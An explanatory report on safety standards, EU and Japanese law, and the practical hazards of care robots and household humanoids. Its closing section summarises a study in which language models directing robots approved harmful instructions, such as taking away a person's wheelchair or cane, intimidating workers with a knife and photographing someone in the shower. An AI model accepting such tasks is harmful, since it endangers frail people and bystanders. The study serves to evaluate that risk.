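Standards and laws require the manufacturer of a care robot to look for hazards, reduce them in a set order and make the stop function reliable. They are much less specific about how hard a robot may press on a frail person, or how to test a robot that reacts to what people around it do. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, is replacing its main standard for these robots, and a new EU machinery law applies from 20 January 2027.

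### The three robot types in ISO 13482

Japan strongly influenced the first international standard, ISO 13482, which was published in February 2014. Robohub's *ISO to adopt nursing-care robot safety standards* (2013) reported that ISO would start from criteria supplied by the Japanese government, covering help with walking, toileting and lifting, and the monitoring of people with dementia.

ISO (2014) names three types of personal care robot. A mobile servant robot, like Hobbit, travels and does tasks such as fetching things. A physical assistant robot supports or strengthens someone's movements, as HAL does for a carer's back. A person carrier robot takes someone from one place to another. The standard excludes medical devices, toys, industrial robots and anything that travels faster than 20 km/h.

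Bed sensors fit none of the three robot types in ISO 13482 because they have no powered movement. But monitoring devices such as these account for most of the recorded incidents with care robots in Japan. The standard therefore has little bearing on the most common problem, late or missing alerts.

The manufacturer has to consider protective measures for each hazard in a fixed order. If a robot's elbow joint could trap a finger, for example, the manufacturer should first try to remove the hazard through design, perhaps by making the gap too wide to trap a finger or the motor too weak to hurt one. If some risk remains, the manufacturer should then add a safeguard, such as a cover or a sensor that stops the joint. Instructions and warnings come last and address only the risk that is left.

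The order makes sense because a weak motor limits the robot's force even if a sensor fails or a tired carer forgets a warning. Care homes often have to rely on the last measures on the list, because staff can change their own habits after an incident but can't redesign the device.

### From a touch to a stop function

When a safeguard depends on a control system, the manufacturer has to decide how reliable that system must be. ISO 13849-1, a general machinery standard, provides a common method. The manufacturer assesses how serious the injury could be, how often people are exposed to the hazard, and whether they could avoid it. These factors determine the required performance level, from a, the least demanding, to e. Each level sets a range for the safety function's rate of dangerous failures.

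Suppose a robot holds out a cup and, because of a fault, its arm keeps moving and pushes the person. The table applies the method to four situations, using assumed answers about injury and exposure. Ten million hours equals 10,000 robots each running 1,000 hours in a year.

| Situation | Possible injury | Exposure | Can the person avoid it? | Required level | Dangerous failures allowed in 10 million hours |
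|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A healthy adult is standing | Bruise | Daily | Usually | b | Fewer than 100 |
| A frail woman is in an armchair | Bruise or small skin tear | Daily | Hardly | c | Fewer than 30 |
| The same woman is standing | Fall and broken hip | Daily | Hardly | e | Fewer than 1 |
| She is standing, but the arm rarely moves within reach of her | Fall and broken hip | Rare | Hardly | d | Fewer than 10 |

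The robot is the same in every row, but its stop function has to be about a hundred times more reliable for the frail woman who is standing than for the healthy adult. A manufacturer that considers only healthy adults will choose too low a level for frail users.

A dangerous failure here means that the stop wouldn't work if someone needed it. It leads to an injury only if the arm also malfunctions before anyone repairs the stop. To reach level e, designers generally use two independent channels that check each other. For example, a force sensor in the wrist and a current sensor on the motor could each cut the power separately, so a single broken part wouldn't disable the stop.

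The last row shows why the order of measures matters. If a robot hands things over on a tray, as Hobbit did, and moves its arm only when nobody is close, people are rarely exposed to the hazard and the requirement drops by one level. This is somewhat less convenient for the user but may be cheaper than adding a second channel.

The calculation also has a large gap, because it covers broken parts and design errors but not a camera that works exactly as its designers intended and still fails to recognise a person under a blanket. Even an excellent brake won't help then, because nothing triggers it. Stopping can also be the wrong response, as with the lifting machines, because an arm that freezes while pinning someone's wrist to a table keeps pressing.

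### Contact limits measured on healthy adults

A force-sensing stop needs a threshold, but the 2014 standard gave little guidance on where to set it. ISO warned that no exhaustive, internationally recognised pain or injury limits for collisions existed at the time.

ISO followed with limits for factories in 2016, in a specification called ISO/TS 15066. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026) describes it as the first comprehensive framework for people and industrial robots working together, with limits on force, pressure and speed. In 2025 ISO merged this material into its main standard for industrial robots, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025).

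The specification allows a robot to press on the chest with up to 140 N, the forearm with 160 N, the shin with 130 N and the face with 65 N. For a brief knock, the limits double for most of the body but not for the face. The specification also limits pressure separately, because a sharp edge hurts more than a flat pad at the same force. The pressure limits come from a study at the University of Mainz, in which researchers pressed on 29 points on 100 healthy adults until it began to hurt.

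These limits are a reasonable starting point for a factory, where the people near the robot are mostly healthy and of working age, but they are poorly suited to a care home. The researchers measured the onset of pain, assuming that pain comes well before injury. In someone with thin skin or brittle bones, the injury may come first, and a person with advanced dementia or nerve damage may not report any pain. The tests also pressed straight down on the skin, but skin tears often happen when something drags across it.

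The limits also leave out falls. Suppose a woman who weighs 60 kilograms is standing with her centre of mass 5 centimetres in front of her heels, and a robot pushes her backwards at chest height, 1.2 metres above the floor. If she can't step back or hold on to anything, the steady force that starts to tip her is:

60 × 9.81 × 0.05 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 25 N

This push is less than a fifth of the 140 N that the specification allows on the chest. A healthy worker would take a step to keep their balance, but an 85-year-old could fall and break her hip, even if the push didn't hurt her chest.

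For some care robots, however, the limits are too strict to be usable. A standing aid with a chest rest works by pressing against the resident's chest. If the rest carries half the weight of a 60-kilogram resident, it presses with nearly 300 N, more than twice the limit. Such a machine needs limits for long, padded, intended contact, which is very different from a knock from a factory robot.

There seem to be no agreed pain or injury limits for frail older people. Researchers can't ethically press on residents until their skin tears, and pain tests on people who can't give clear answers would be nearly as hard to justify. Tissue tests could help, and so could injury records from care homes, though few homes record which part of a machine touched whom. Until better data exist, a manufacturer could divide the factory limits by a safety factor, but it would have to guess the factor.

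### What the second edition changes

The replacement for the 2014 standard, retitled *Safety requirements for service robots*, will cover far more robots. It applies to personal, professional and commercial uses, so it includes cleaning and delivery robots as well as care robots. It still excludes industrial and medical uses. ISO listed it in June 2026 as a final draft in the approval phase. It does not seem to have been published by early December, so the 2014 edition is still current.

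*ISO/PWI 13482*, a notice from the British standards body BSI, gives the reasons for the revision. In 2014 the market was new and there was little experience of real use, so the first edition paid too little attention to the particular hazards of each type of robot. Manufacturers also could not meet some of its requirements with the parts on sale. The revision is meant to reflect those limits and draw on what manufacturers learned from having their robots certified.

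A fall is just as harmful when suitable brakes or sensors are unavailable. Dropping requirements that no one can meet is sensible, but sometimes the right response may be to keep a robot off the market until the parts exist. Certification also provides little experience with residents, because it usually ends before the robot has spent a year among them.

The draft that ISO circulated for comment in 2024 has 124 pages, compared with 79 in the first edition. According to its contents list, the draft covers most hazards in the same order: safe design, safeguards, instructions, then verification and validation, meaning checks that the measures work. A separate chapter on wearable robots includes injuries from pushing a joint beyond its range of motion.

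The draft covers several problems from the field trials. One is how to move a robot in an emergency, which people had to do with Henry about three times a day. Others are power failure, unauthorised use, and robots that take orders from more than one control device. The draft also covers cybersecurity and data privacy. Its method for setting the reliability of safety functions uses severity, probability and the possibility of avoidance, much like the example above.

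According to the German summary of the European version of the ISO (2024) draft, the draft contains no requirements for transporting people, although person carriers were one of the three robot types in the first edition. It is unclear whether "transporting" would include lifting someone from a bed to a wheelchair. If it does, the new standard would leave out some of the machines that put the most force on residents' bodies. The final text may differ from the draft.

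### Does the revision test how people and robots interact?

The best-known public criticism of the revision comes from Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute. In an IEEE Spectrum interview, *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), Lee argues that a home robot's safety depends on the person as well as the machine, because the robot changes what the person does, which changes what the robot perceives and does next. In Lee's view, the standard recognises hazards such as unpredictable behaviour and wrong autonomous decisions, but has no binding criteria or test methods for hazards that arise from this loop.

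Care robots have already produced hazards of this kind. For example, Hobbit confused touches with gestures, and a resident nearly fell while avoiding a sensor mat. Both devices worked roughly as their designers intended, and the danger came from how the person and the device responded to each other.

A manufacturer might avoid such trouble by limiting where and with whom a robot works. Lee objects that a home robot that is safe only with healthy adults in standard rooms isn't really a home robot, because children, visitors, pets and clutter are normal in homes. This objection is convincing for a general household assistant, but less so for a lifting machine, which a carer can reserve for residents who have passed a suitability check.

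The complaint about missing tests is somewhat overstated. ISO/TR 23482-1, a 2020 technical report that *Physical AI* (2026) lists in its references, describes safety-related test methods for ISO 13482. A companion ISO document guides designers who have little experience of risk assessment. Both are guidance, so manufacturers don't have to follow them. The 2024 draft also has a separate verification heading for most hazards, but the headings don't show how demanding the tests are.

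However, the space the draft gives each topic supports Lee. It devotes about eight pages to robot motion, including stability and collisions, about one page to autonomous decisions and actions, and at most one page to mental stress. *Who Owns The Robot?*, a 2025 study of robots for wellbeing, says the first edition doesn't appear to address psychological and emotional safety. A resident's distress when staff take Paro away would be hard to place in either edition.

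Lee also objects that the working groups don't systematically include the people whom home robots will affect most, especially older adults. Someone has to decide whose walk counts as normal and how much risk is acceptable, and Lee considers these value judgments that engineers shouldn't make unnoticed. For example, a robot designed on the assumption that people will step aside within a second doesn't account for those who can't.

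BSI's published reasons for the revision fit this criticism, since they mention manufacturers' experience but not that of residents or carers. Anyone can send BSI a comment, and ISO's draft was open for comment in 2024, but few care-home residents will buy and read a 124-page technical draft. Paying older people and carers to take part would help, as would trying out proposed tests with them. These steps would probably come too late for this edition, because a final draft normally goes to a yes-or-no vote with no further technical changes.

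Lee's call for enforcement is in effect directed at governments, because ISO can't fine a manufacturer or recall a robot. A standard gains force when a law, a court or a buyer relies on it.

### Standards for balancing robots and consumer robots

A two-legged humanoid needs power to stay upright, so switching it off can make it fall. ISO is writing a standard for such robots, ISO 25785-1, but it covers only industrial sites closed to the public and explicitly excludes household use. By June 2026 the standard had reached the committee draft, an early stage. *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, an article by Novanta, a parts supplier that takes part in the work, dates the start of that work to July 2025 and describes a three-year timeline. Publication is therefore unlikely before mid-2028.

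For household robots, the draft of ISO 25785-1 refers manufacturers to other standards such as ISO 13482. The revised ISO 13482 will address stability, but the work specifically on balancing robots is for factories. Companies may well sell humanoids to households before any standard fully addresses the risk of one falling on a person. ISO has also begun a standard on requirements common to service and industrial robots, which could eventually help apply lessons from one setting to the other.

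UL 3300, a standard from the American safety organisation UL, fits a household assistant more closely. It covers robots that consumers and businesses use for service, communication, information, education and entertainment. It addresses the hazards of any electrical appliance, such as shock, fire and faulty batteries, as well as those of a machine that moves among people. Like the ISO standards, it is voluntary unless a law or a customer requires it. A certificate is useful evidence that a robot won't catch fire, but it can't replace checking whether the robot suits a particular frail person.

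### European law in December 2026

EU law is changing in stages, and the dates matter for anyone planning to sell or buy a care robot.

| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the AI Act, including the duty to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI unless this is obvious |
| 9 December 2026 | New product liability rules, for products that reach the market after this date |
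| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act duties for listed high-risk uses, such as recognising emotions |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act duties for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices, and matching duties for machinery |

The Machinery Regulation replaces a 2006 directive that applies until January. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from EUROGIP, a French body that follows workplace safety in Europe, explains that the new law also covers software, autonomous systems and cybersecurity. The law's safety requirements extend to psychological stress that working with a machine may cause. Manufacturers can show that they meet these requirements by following a standard that the EU has officially recognised for this purpose. The revised ISO 13482 has an annex prepared for this, but manufacturers cannot rely on it until the standard is published and recognised.

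Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves, but according to EUbusiness, six categories need certification by an independent body. Two of these involve safety functions that use machine learning and have "self-evolving" behaviour. A robot that stops when a simple sensor detects too much force would generally fall outside these two categories. A robot that uses a learned vision system to determine when to stop might fall within them, though it is unclear whether the wording covers a system that no longer learns after it is sold.

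The Machinery Regulation may not apply to a general household assistant at all. It excludes household appliances for domestic use if EU rules on low-voltage or radio equipment cover them. A robot vacuum cleaner is clearly a household appliance. A robot that both washes dishes and helps someone out of a chair is harder to classify, and its manufacturer might prefer to call it an appliance. The sensible reading is that a machine meant to support a person's body is more than a household appliance, but a regulator or court may have to settle this.

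The European Union's AI Act treats AI as high-risk when it is a safety component of certain products, or is itself such a product, and the product needs an independent assessment. The duties for high-risk AI include managing risks, keeping records, allowing human oversight and reaching suitable levels of accuracy and robustness. These duties were due to apply to AI in products from August 2027, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them by a year and removed machinery from the Act's direct high-risk regime.

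The European Commission must now write duties into the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. These duties must apply by 2 August 2028. Monitoring and incident reporting could help a lot, since Japanese manufacturers rarely hear about problems from care homes. But the AI Act defines a serious incident as one that has led to death, serious harm or similar damage, so near misses, such as a carer catching a resident in time, would not have to be reported.

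A single robot may fall under both the AI Act and machinery law. If a companion robot infers from a resident's face or voice that she is sad, the AI Act generally treats this as a high-risk use in its own right, with duties that apply from December 2027. The safety software in the same robot's arm would come under machinery law. Since February 2025, the Act has also banned AI that exploits weaknesses due to age or disability to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. This ban could apply to a robot that talks a confused resident into buying things.

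The delay happened because the standards for high-risk AI were not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines for them in April and August 2025. By October 2026 the bodies had published one, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. Without standards, a manufacturer would have had to guess what counted as accurate enough.

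*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the Act's demands on high-risk systems are excessive and that the changes are mostly cosmetic and have only provided more time. EUROGIP points out that the EU intends to reorganise the duties rather than abolish them, and that the result depends on what the Commission writes. The two views are compatible. A separate concern for frail users is that companies may sell the first household assistants before the duties modelled on the AI Act apply to machinery, which may not happen until August 2028. In the meantime, some of the Machinery Regulation's own rules on AI will apply from January 2027, including certification for certain safety functions that use machine learning.

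Robots already on sale may also avoid the Act's high-risk duties for longer. If a company sells the first unit of a model before the duties start, it can keep selling that model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. A household robot will probably receive new software every few weeks, so regulators will have to decide when an update that changes how it moves near people counts as a significant change.

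### When a care robot is a medical device

A robot counts as a medical device in the EU if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as treating a disease or compensating for a disability. The manufacturer's labels, instructions and advertising all count as evidence of that intention, so the same hardware may or may not be a medical device depending on how the manufacturer describes it. For example, a mattress sensor sold to detect breathing disorders is a medical device, but one that alerts staff when a resident is getting up may be ordinary equipment. Patient hoists are usually medical devices of the lowest risk class. HAL has a medical version for patients and other versions for carers and workers. In the United States, Paro, which looks like a toy, is a medical device.

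Classifying a robot as a medical device changes which safety rules apply. ISO 13482 doesn't cover medical devices, which have their own standards and often need clinical evidence. High-risk AI in medical devices also stays directly under the AI Act. Perhaps the most useful difference is that the manufacturer of a hoist classified as a medical device has to report some near misses that it wouldn't have to report if the same machine were ordinary equipment. This is because EU law counts an incident with a medical device as serious if it led, or might have led, to death or a serious decline in someone's health.

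Manufacturers have a reason to avoid medical claims, which bring stricter rules. A company can avoid those rules by describing its robot as a helper for daily living, even if most buyers are frail. This is hard to defend for a robot that holds up a person who can't stand, though it may be fair for one that carries laundry.

### Compensation after an injury

Under EU product liability law, an injured person has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The new directive makes clear that software counts as a product. A manufacturer can be liable for a faulty update, or for failing to supply an update needed for safety. Medically recognised psychological harm can also qualify for compensation.

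The new rules also make claims about complicated robots easier to prove. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and may presume a defect if one is likely but the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove. The court has to consider the needs of the people a product was meant for when judging whether it was safe enough. A manufacturer that advertises a robot for people over 80 would therefore find it hard to defend itself by arguing that a healthy adult could have stepped out of the robot's way.

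Liability still depends on someone noticing that the robot contributed to the accident, which is hard when it fails without any obvious sign. Logs could show the failure, but only if the robot records what its sensors detected and the family knows to ask for the records.

### Certification and accident reports in Japan

Japan does not generally require care robots to be certified before sale. Manufacturers can apply for certification voluntarily, and Panasonic's Resyone received one of the first ISO 13482 certificates in 2014. Japan adopted the standard as JIS B 8445 in 2016 and added national standards for particular types of robot, including aids that support the wearer's lower back. A test centre that opened in Tsukuba in 2010 can check stability, collisions and durability. Robots with a medical purpose must go through the separate system for medical devices.

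Accidents are reported through two routes. One is through the care facility, which must report an accident to its municipality if a resident dies or needs treatment by a doctor. The first report is normally due within five days. It covers the resident's care, and statistics on these accidents can easily omit the equipment involved, as Kitakyushu's show.

The other route is for consumer products, whose manufacturers and importers must notify the Consumer Affairs Agency within ten days of learning of a serious accident. Serious accidents include deaths, fires and injuries that take at least 30 days to treat. A broken hip would qualify, but a skin tear that heals in two weeks would not. A machine sold only to care facilities may not count as a consumer product.

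A household assistant sold to families would normally fall under the consumer rules, so its manufacturer would have to report the worst accidents. But a family, unlike a care home, would not have to report a fall that needed only a few stitches. Neither the consumer rules nor the care-home rules require anyone to report a near miss.

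## What changes when a robot does general work in a private home?

A general household assistant would do far more kinds of work than a care robot, for anyone who asks, and usually with no trained carer nearby. It would bring many of the hazards that care homes have recorded, plus some new ones, such as carrying out a harmful request or falling on someone. Several companies are taking orders for household robots or testing them in homes, but so far the robots either do only a few chores or depend on remote human help.

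### What is on sale and on trial

The best-known household robot is NEO, a soft-bodied humanoid 1.68 metres tall. Its maker, 1X, opened orders in October 2025 at $20,000, or $499 a month. Jang, Sleeper and Børnich (2025) promised in *NEO Home Robot* that NEO would open doors for guests, fetch items and turn off the lights from the first day. For chores that NEO doesn't know, the owner can book a "1X Expert" to guide it remotely, which is called teleoperation.

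Reporters who tried NEO found it much less independent. Computerra's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) describes a day Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal spent with it. NEO put forks in a dishwasher, wiped a table, folded a sweater and took water from the fridge, but an operator in a virtual-reality headset controlled it throughout. When the hosts of the New York Times podcast Hard Fork tried it, NEO couldn't pick an object up off the floor and lost its balance, and a person again finished the tasks.

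NEO may have improved a lot since the Journal's test, which DroneXL (2025) reported in the week orders opened. But in July 2026, *1X NEO机器人手部大升级* (钟, 2026) cited WIRED's finding that engineers had pre-programmed or steered some of the movements in 1X's newer videos. 1X planned to reach its first private customers in the United States by the end of 2026. According to OODA Loop's *1X NEO*, the company had not specified which functions would work without help.

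Figure, another humanoid maker, has published a more informative test. It rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and had its robots tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that the robots completed 56 percent of the trials. An otherwise identical model that hadn't first trained on Figure's large dataset of human behaviour completed 9 percent.

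In Figure's trials in rented homes, a robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys, got no credit for partial completion, and failed if a person had to step in for safety even once, according to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*. The robots had learned the three chores elsewhere but had never seen these homes or objects. 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) reports 237 successes in 420 trials, or 56 percent. The other 183 trials could include anything from a toy left under the sofa to a robot that someone had to stop before it hit something. For safety, knowing how many failures were of each kind matters more than the overall success rate. The rented homes also lacked a resident who might get up during a chore and walk behind the robot.

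In the newest trial, the American company Sunday put its wheeled robot Memo in the homes of 20 households from its waiting list for several weeks this autumn. According to the company's results, reported in *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了* (周, 2026), Memo folded 1,860 items of clothing in 121 sessions with no hardware faults, and worked without teleoperation for 99.8 percent of the task time. Human interventions took less than three minutes on average.

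The share of time that people spent steering Memo doesn't show how often it needed help. Assuming each session took half an hour, the 121 sessions lasted about 60 hours, and people steered Memo for about seven minutes in total. Each intervention lasted less than three minutes, so there were at least three, or about one in every 40 sessions. This is still a very good result for a robot in an unfamiliar home. But folding clothes involves soft, light objects and little movement through the house, so the result is weak evidence of how Memo would handle a kettle or support someone who needs an arm to lean on.

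Most other household robots are at an earlier stage. *Forget the LG CLOiD* (Morgan, 2026) reports that Weave Robotics is taking pre-orders for Isaac 1, a laundry-folding robot, at 8,000 dollars. *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of robotics news, reports that the start-up Tuesday Labs is taking deposits for a two-legged robot called Voxel. Deliveries are due in 2028 or later, and the hardware still needs a major redesign. Tesla has begun producing its Optimus humanoid.

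None of these companies seems to have reported an injury in a home. This is weak evidence of safety, because the robots have worked few hours, mostly with their makers watching, and nobody has to report near misses. NEO's loss of balance would have counted as a near miss if a person had been standing close by, and it became public only because journalists were there.

### Humanoids in Japanese care

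Japan aims to have 10 million AI robots across its whole economy by 2040, when its population will have shrunk by almost 11 million, according to *Japan desperately wants 10 million AI robots by 2040* (Udinmwen, 2026). The robots now on trial in care do very modest work. At Juko Osu Hospital in Nagoya, for example, a wheeled humanoid called D1 has carried dishes on a tray.

Donut Robotics, a Tokyo start-up, has been testing cinnamon, its two-legged humanoid robot, since July 2026 at a home run by Charm Care, which operates more than 100 private nursing homes. The company's press release, APOC Wire's *Japan's donut robotics and Charm Care Build New Eldercare Business Model* (2026), describes the robot's patrol function as complete. The companies next want cinnamon to go to residents who press the call button and help with their requests, but they are only beginning to develop this. They report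 that residents responded positively but give no numbers, and Charm Care has a financial interest in good results because it is investing 300 million yen in Donut.

A third company, Enactic, showed its robot Ena at a Tokyo welfare-equipment fair in October. Ena shook out a T-shirt, folded it, put it in a tote bag and closed the zip, while an employee steered it remotely. 서 (2026), in *'세탁물 정리하는 로봇, 삼킴 살피는 AI' 日 돌봄 해법은[르포]*, reports that Enactic wants to give robots the jobs that care staff don't have to do themselves, such as cleaning and sorting laundry.

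Starting with laundry and dishes seems wise, because mistakes such as a badly folded shirt hurt nobody. Answering a call button is much riskier. A resident who rings at night often wants to go to the toilet, and a robot that arrives but can't support them may encourage them to stand up. If the robot only asks what they need and tells a carer, it could save the carer a wasted trip. Either way, trials in staffed buildings won't show how the robot performs when no carer can come.

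### From a spoken request to a movement

Many of the newest robots use a vision-language-action model, a single AI system that takes in camera images and words and produces movements. If someone asks for the blue mug on the kitchen table, the part of the model that learned from images and text identifies the mug and what should happen to it. It passes this to a second part as a set of numbers, not as a sentence a person could read. The second part combines those numbers with the robot's current sensor readings and calculates how each joint should move.

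In Figure's *Helix*, the part that handles goals works slowly, while the part that controls movement issues commands 200 times a second. The later version in *Introducing Helix 02* controls the whole body, from legs to fingers, using cameras in the head and palms, touch sensors in the fingertips and the position of every joint. A further layer, which Figure trained in simulation, keeps the robot balanced.

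This division matters when something changes suddenly. Assuming the goal layer updates eight times a second and the hand moves at half a metre per second, the hand travels about 6 centimetres between updates. The fast layer can react sooner if it has been trained to, for example by easing its grip when a mug slips. But only the slower goal layer is likely to recognise that the person reaching for the same mug is unsteady and might grab the robot's arm for support.

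The robot's model also learns its movements from examples, so it has no written instruction to keep a hot drink upright or stay clear of someone's feet. Engineers can't find a missing rule by reading the program. They have to test the robot many times to estimate how often it goes wrong, or add a separate system that limits its speed and force whatever the model commands.

### An open list of tasks

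Makers of care robots analyse hazards for one intended use. For a standing lift, they can check what could fail during the approach, the lift, the turn and the release, and exclude users who can't bear weight on their legs. The list of hazards is long but finite, and it stays valid until someone changes the machine.

A general household assistant has no fixed list of intended uses. Even if it could perform only 30 actions on 200 objects in 10 situations, there would be 60,000 combinations. Spending ten minutes on each would take 10,000 hours, and the next software update might add another action. In January 2026, 1X announced a model that it said enables its NEO robot "to turn any request into an AI capability on demand" (1X, 2026). If that is true, nobody can list all the intended uses before the robot is sold.

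Most of the combinations are harmless, and engineers could group them and separately analyse anything involving heat, blades or heavy objects. Grouping tasks this way works less well when the danger depends on the circumstances. Moving a walking frame out of the hallway is helpful if it belongs to a visitor who has gone home, but if its owner is in the bathroom, doing so may leave them stranded or make them fall on the way out. Similarly, fetching a box of tablets takes the same movements as fetching a box of tea, but can be more dangerous.

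A manufacturer can rule out whole categories of work, such as lifting people or handling medicine, but users may ignore these limits. A man who has slid off his chair and can't reach his phone will probably ask a strong robot beside him to pull him up. 1X says NEO can lift more than 68 kilograms, though the company doesn't offer it for lifting people. A sound hazard analysis would therefore have to include this request, even if the manual forbids lifting people.

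### A stranger at the controls

Remote operators make today's household robots more useful and, in some ways, safer. An operator can notice a smoking pan or a person lying on the floor that the robot's model might miss. The owner of 1X's NEO robot chooses a task and a time in an app, and an operator controls the robot to do the work. 1X also uses these sessions to train its model.

Remote operators who work by appointment give less protection than it may seem. An operator booked for three o'clock can't help a robot that gets stuck at ten past nine holding a pot of soup. Connection delay also slows the operator's response. If the picture and the command together take 0.2 seconds, a hand moving at half a metre per second travels 10 centimetres in that time. If the connection fails, the robot has to put down whatever it is holding and reach a safe state on its own.

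Operators are also expensive. 1X has built a factory with a planned capacity of 10,000 robots in its first year, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI-backed 1X opens California factory targeting 10,000 home humanoid robots*. If each robot needed an hour of help a day, the company would have to fill 1,250 eight-hour shifts every day. It will have a strong incentive to reduce that help, perhaps before the robots are ready. Better models could make that safe, but buyers should be able to see how often operators still step in.

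Bernt Børnich, the chief executive of 1X, has said that early buyers of its NEO robot must accept that an employee will see them and their home through the cameras. Computerra lists several privacy protections: the operator needs the owner's permission to connect, a ring on the robot's head lights up during a session, and the software can blur people. The Robot Report adds that owners can set "no go" zones that NEO never enters.

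These are good features, but some reduce safety. People often fall in bathrooms and bedrooms, which many owners will put off limits. An operator who sees a blurred face may not notice that the person is wincing. The owner's permission also doesn't cover everyone else in the home. A visiting nurse, for example, may not know what the lit ring means. A reasonable compromise is to keep blurring on during ordinary chores and let the resident turn it off when they ask for help.

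### What a home lacks

Care home staff learn which button stops the robot and what a strange noise means. Few families will get more than a short introduction to a household robot, and it may be given to a daughter who lives in another city. Her father, who has to live with the robot, may never have wanted it. A carer who visits for half an hour a day has even less reason to learn how it works.

In a private home, nobody is responsible for checking whether the robot still suits the person it helps. At the time of purchase, a father may walk well and enjoy giving the robot orders. A year later, he may have had a stroke that weakened one side of his body, and the robot may have had 20 software updates. Any check done at purchase would then be out of date for both him and the robot. A doctor or physiotherapist might notice the weakness without thinking of the robot, while the manufacturer knows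 about the updates but not the stroke.

A second carer is perhaps the hardest safeguard to replace in a private home. When a care home resident starts sliding out of a lift, one carer can hold them while another lowers it. If a household robot pins someone's sleeve against a worktop when nobody else is home, they may have only one hand free and be unable to reach the robot's switch. A remote operator could move the arm away, but only if the person has managed to call one and the robot still works.

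Maintenance is easier to provide, because a manufacturer can monitor motor temperatures and battery condition remotely, but someone has to be there to tighten a screw or wipe grease off a camera. An owner may also put off a repair if it means weeks without the robot. Care homes aren't reliably better at maintenance, since many check their sensors only occasionally or not at all, but they usually have a staff member who could be given the job.

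Care homes hold incident meetings where staff discuss what went wrong, but private homes have no equivalent. A woman who trips over the robot may blame herself, or keep quiet because she fears her children will move her into a care home. However, a manufacturer could detect some dangers much better than care homes can. With logs from 10,000 household robots, it could spot a pattern that no single home would notice, such as robots braking too late on dark carpets. It would have to look for such patterns and keep even embarrassing records.

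### What happens if the robot falls?

A robot that falls releases the energy it had from standing up. For a mass m with its centre of mass at height h, that energy is mgh, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. With NEO's mass rounded to 30 kilograms and an assumed height of 0.8 metres, this gives:

30 × 9.81 × 0.8 ≈ 235 joules (J)

A 5-kilogram sack of potatoes dropped from 4.8 metres releases the same energy. The total depends on the robot's size, posture and load. The inputs in the table are assumed, except for the two robots' weights and the 25 kilograms that NEO can carry.

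| Robot | Energy released |
|---|---|
| NEO standing, centre of mass at 0.8 m | 235 J |
| NEO crouching, centre of mass at 0.4 m | 118 J |
| NEO standing with a 25 kg load held 1 m up | 480 J |
| A 70 kg humanoid such as Unitree's H2, centre of mass at 0.9 m | 618 J |

A person in the way would absorb only part of NEO's 235 J, because most of the energy would go into the floor and the robot itself. If a tenth of it went into someone's shin, and the shin and the robot's surface gave way by 2 centimetres in total, the average force would be 23.5 J ÷ 0.02 m, or nearly 1,200 N. Another 5 centimetres of soft padding would reduce that to about 340 N. NEO's soft body and low weight therefore make it safer, but even 340 N is above the 260 N that the factory specification allows for a brief knock on the shin of a healthy adult.

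A light robot can still push hard. One that lifts 68 kilograms can exert well over 600 N, while a steady push of about 25 N was enough to tip over the standing woman in the earlier example. A robot quieter than a refrigerator, as 1X promises, could also startle someone with poor hearing or sight by appearing right behind them.

A two-legged robot can't avoid a fall by switching off, because it has to keep correcting its balance to stay upright. Without those corrections, any small lean moves its weight to one side of the feet, which makes the lean grow. In a simple pendulum model of a stiff body with its centre of mass 0.8 metres above the ground, a 1-degree lean grows to 20 degrees in about one second. If the joints go limp, the robot folds at the knees instead, which lowers the energy of the fall but makes it harder to predict where it will land.

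Locking the joints with brakes might keep the robot standing, but only if both feet are flat on the floor and its weight is over them. If it were in the middle of a step, it would topple. The better response to most faults is to put down any load, crouch and then sit or kneel, which reduces the robot's potential energy as its body gets lower. But that takes several seconds of power and a working balance system, so it can't help if the balance system has failed. A reserve battery and a second, simpler controller would cover more cases but add weight.

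Wheeled robots largely avoid this problem because a wide, heavy base stays upright without power. But they can't climb stairs and may get stuck on thresholds, as Hobbit would have without ramps. For an older person who lives on one floor, a wheeled robot seems clearly safer. The case for legs is stronger in a house with stairs, though a falling robot can also do the most damage there.

### Can the models recognise a dangerous request?

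In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2025), Azeem, Hundt (the roboticist who reviewed Wright's book) and colleagues tested whether language models are fit to direct robots. They gave several models harmful instructions for a robot in everyday settings, such as a kitchen or an older person's home, and examined whether the models accepted the tasks as suitable and feasible. Some instructions stated the harm openly, while others only implied it.

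Every model approved at least one instruction that could seriously harm someone. The models overwhelmingly approved a request to take away a person's wheelchair, crutch or cane. People who depend on these aids have compared having them taken away to having a leg broken. Some models also approved waving a kitchen knife to intimidate office workers, or photographing someone in the shower without consent.

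The models in the study are now old, and they answered questions without controlling a real robot, so the results don't give a failure rate for the robots on sale today. They do show that a model can respond fluently and still fail to account for why someone needs a walking stick. When a model is asked to move a mobility aid, it has to establish whose aid it is, who is asking and whether the owner will need it soon. It shouldn't refuse every such request, because the owner of a wheelchair may well want the robot to fold it up and put it in the hall.

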